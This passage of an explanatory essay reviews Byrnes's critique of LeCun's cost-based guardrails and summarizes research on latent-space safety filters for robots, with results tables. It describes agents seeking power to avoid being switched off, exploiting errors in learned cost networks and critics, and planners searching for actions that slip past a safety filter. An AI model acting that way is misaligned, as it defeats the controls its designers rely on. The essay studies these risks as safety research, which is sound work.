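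Part of Byrnes's argument concerns the drives that LeCun lists for the agent's own benefit, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it, for example by gaining power over the people around it. He says removing these drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Treating the agent well would not solve the problem either, because it would be kind in return only if its cost function gave it a reason to.

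The other part concerns the terms meant to make the agent kind. LeCun doesn't explain how to write them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would label video frames by whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network would learn to predict these labels, and the designers would then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. An agent with this cost might strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, since they would seem happy and might thank it.

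Byrnes thinks the agent could also exploit errors in two learned parts of the system:

- The frozen network may misjudge situations unlike its training images. An agent that enjoys videos of happy people could edit them until it found textures that produce an absurdly high score.
- The critic may misjudge unusual plans. An agent that considers a huge range of plans would tend to find the ones whose future cost the critic underestimates. Turner's argument against optimizing evaluations raises much the same concern.

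Freezing the intrinsic cost prevents neither error. It stops the agent from changing the formula, but a mistake in the formula stays there too.

One reader of the post pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives latent states rather than raw images, which might make it harder to fool. Byrnes replied that this could reduce the first problem but not remove it, and that labeling would become harder because people would have to judge states they cannot read. He also asked how a fixed module could keep working while the encoder that supplies its input keeps learning. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up. A third proposed that the cost module could learn about human feelings mainly from unlabeled video. Byrnes considers such pretraining ordinary good practice but thinks it does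 not address the hard problem.

LeCun's simpler guardrails avoid some of these objections. "Don't run people over" is much easier to define than empathy, and engineers can test it with dummies. But a robot could obey it and still do harm in ways no rule mentions, which may be why LeCun also wants empathy and submission. His later statements still do not give a formula for either of those two guardrails.

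### Writing the cost and keeping the planner to it

Byrnes separates two questions that LeCun's proposal tends to merge. The first is whether a low intrinsic cost means the agent is doing what its designers wanted, which AI safety researchers call outer alignment. The second is whether the plans that look good to the agent actually have a low intrinsic cost, which they call inner alignment.

An explicit cost seems to help more with the second question. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of LeCun's paper, *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, observes that the agent is designed as an optimizer, so it may well pursue the right goal if someone can specify the cost. The commenter also warns that many simple costs, such as one for human pain, could lead a sufficiently advanced system to cause a catastrophe.

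The coffee example can fail on either question. If the detector recognizes spills on the table but ignores coffee in someone's lap, the designers wrote the wrong cost, and better predictions would not help. If the detector is meant to cover both but classifies the swinging cup as safe, the designers intended the right cost, but the planner can still choose an unsafe plan, and a more accurate detector would help. With a learned detector, the boundary between the two questions is partly a matter of definition, because the network is both the specification and a fallible estimate of what its labels were supposed to mean.

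### Filters that recognize when failure is unavoidable

A detector that recognizes only the harm may react too late. Once a robot has jerked an open bag of candy upwards, the candy will spill even if the robot stops. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter meant to intervene before that point. They used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable.

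They first train a classifier $\ell$ on labeled images, so that $\ell(z)$ is negative if the latent state $z$ shows a failure. A second network then learns a safety value $V$ from rollouts in the world model:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\}$$

where $\hat z'$ is the state that the model predicts after action $a$. Suppose a block is tilting but has not fallen, so $\ell(z) = 0.5$. If every action leads to a state with a value of −1, the tilting block already has a value of −1. If one action leads to a state with a value of 0.3, the value is 0.3 and the block can still be saved. Because the formula takes a minimum over time instead of a sum, later progress cannot make up for a failure.

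The filter works with any controller. At each step, it predicts the result of the controller's proposed action. If the predicted state's value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the action the filter rates safest.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate the correct answer. From 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it in 240, and a learned filter given the car's exact position did so in 246. When they trained the world model without any right turns, the filter became too cautious, classifying states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

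The researchers then compared the filter with other ways of limiting harm. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The researchers had trained the basic policy with a penalty for toppling a block and tuned the penalty's weight. SQRL, an alternative filter, estimates the risk of a violation and overrides actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. The table gives results as percentages of 50 trials.

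| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Many failures remained with the penalty because the policy still lifted the green block when doing so knocked over a red one. Halving SQRL's risk limit prevented few additional failures and made the robot give up on most trials. The latent filter did best on all three measures, but it reduced failures only from 18 to 10, and with 50 trials, part of that difference could be due to chance.

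A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model was a version of DINO-WM, trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the robot picking up a bag and spilling candy. The researchers labeled the spills by hand. They deliberately taught one policy bad habits by training it on bags that were sealed inside, which didn't spill when lifted from the wrong end. With open bags, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 trials with or without it.

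The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colors and on a black tablecloth. But it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. With the classic M&Ms, it started to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognized the bags as similar, but the predictor had not learned how a stiffer bag moves. The definition of a spill was the same for both brands, so the failure was in enforcing the rule rather than in how the designers wrote it.

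### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

A filter that learns inside a world model can exploit the model's errors as a planner does, because it searches for the action with the highest predicted safety. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car, where the training data never showed the car entering a certain dangerous area. When the model predicted what would happen there, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A filter trained on such predictions would classify driving into the area as safe.

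Their method, UNISafe, trains several extra predictors and measures how much they disagree about the result of an action. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure:

$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

Suppose a predicted state looks safe, with $\ell(z) = 0.8$, but the disagreement is 1.5 and the threshold is 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the result is −0.5, so the state counts as a failure. Previous methods used similar penalties to raise task success. Here the uncertainty also affects the values of earlier states, so the filter can steer the robot away before it reaches unfamiliar states.

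As with adversarial plans, the novelty of the predicted state is a poor warning sign on its own. In a test with no failures in the training data, a filter based on the novelty of the latent state detected only 56% of unsafe states. Judging the state and action together raised this to 87%, and UNISafe's measure reached 95%. But detection depends heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 reduced UNISafe's rate to 43%.

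Conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold. This statistical method uses held-out recordings to guarantee a limit on how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar. It doesn't guarantee that the filter detects every unfamiliar transition, or that the model predicts familiar ones correctly.

In a larger test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives percentages for 1,000 starting positions. The third row shows results for the earlier filter of Nakamura and colleagues, and the last row shows results for a version of UNISafe whose uncertainty measure does not separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness.

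| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained only on safe recordings | 71 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, mixed uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the earlier filter, a difference too large to be explained by chance, but it overrode about five times as many actions and left more trials unfinished. The version with mixed uncertainty had slightly fewer failures but completed far fewer tasks. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked over the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the earlier filter did.

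Byrnes anticipated this kind of repair in a footnote. He sees some promise in penalizing an agent for entering unfamiliar situations, but expects the obvious versions to stop it from learning new things or doing research. The tradeoff is mild in the block results because a robot can pull out blocks without trying unfamiliar actions, whereas an agent has to try them to invent something.

### What later filters add

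The filter for Skittles has its rule built in, so a new rule requires new training. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this retraining by training the filter on many possible constraints, each represented by an image. A user can then change the rule by supplying an image of what to avoid, though this image can be ambiguous in the same way as a goal image. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how conservative the filter is during use, based on how wrong the world model's predictions turn out to be.

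Neither method can recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. For example, an open bag and one that is sealed inside may look identical to the camera. If ten of 100 lifts with the same latent state and action cause a spill, the filter must either allow those ten or block the 90 harmless lifts as well.

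The paper measures how conservative a filter must be when it relies on a given latent state. It also compares three ways to use the safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, helping to train the world model itself, or training a separate encoder just for the filter. A separate encoder could keep details that the planner's encoder discards, but only if those details are visible in the images.

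These experiments support the more modest part of LeCun's case. Engineers can teach a robot to avoid a harm that is hard to define by formula, as they did for the Skittles with 1,300 labeled recordings. The same filter can block unsafe actions from several controllers. But the filters still allowed failures in about a fifth of the simulated block trials, and both research groups say that their complete systems have no formal safety guarantee. The experiments tested rules about objects on a table, not empathy, submission to humans, or an agent capable of changing its own guardrails.

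The filters have also had little testing against search. The actions in these tests came from trained policies, a person or recordings, none of which chose actions for their ability to pass the filter. A planner that used the filter as a constraint would compare thousands of plans and keep only those that pass, including any dangerous ones that the filter misses. Keeping the filter outside the search avoids this selection, but a controller can still propose dangerous actions repeatedly. The Skittles filter checked 15 actions per second. If a controller proposed a dangerous action every time and the filter independently missed one in 100, the chance of a miss within five seconds would be about even. Real misses are probably not independent, since a filter that rejects an action once will usually reject it again in the same state. It is therefore hard to estimate how often a planner would get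 past such a filter unless the two are tested together.
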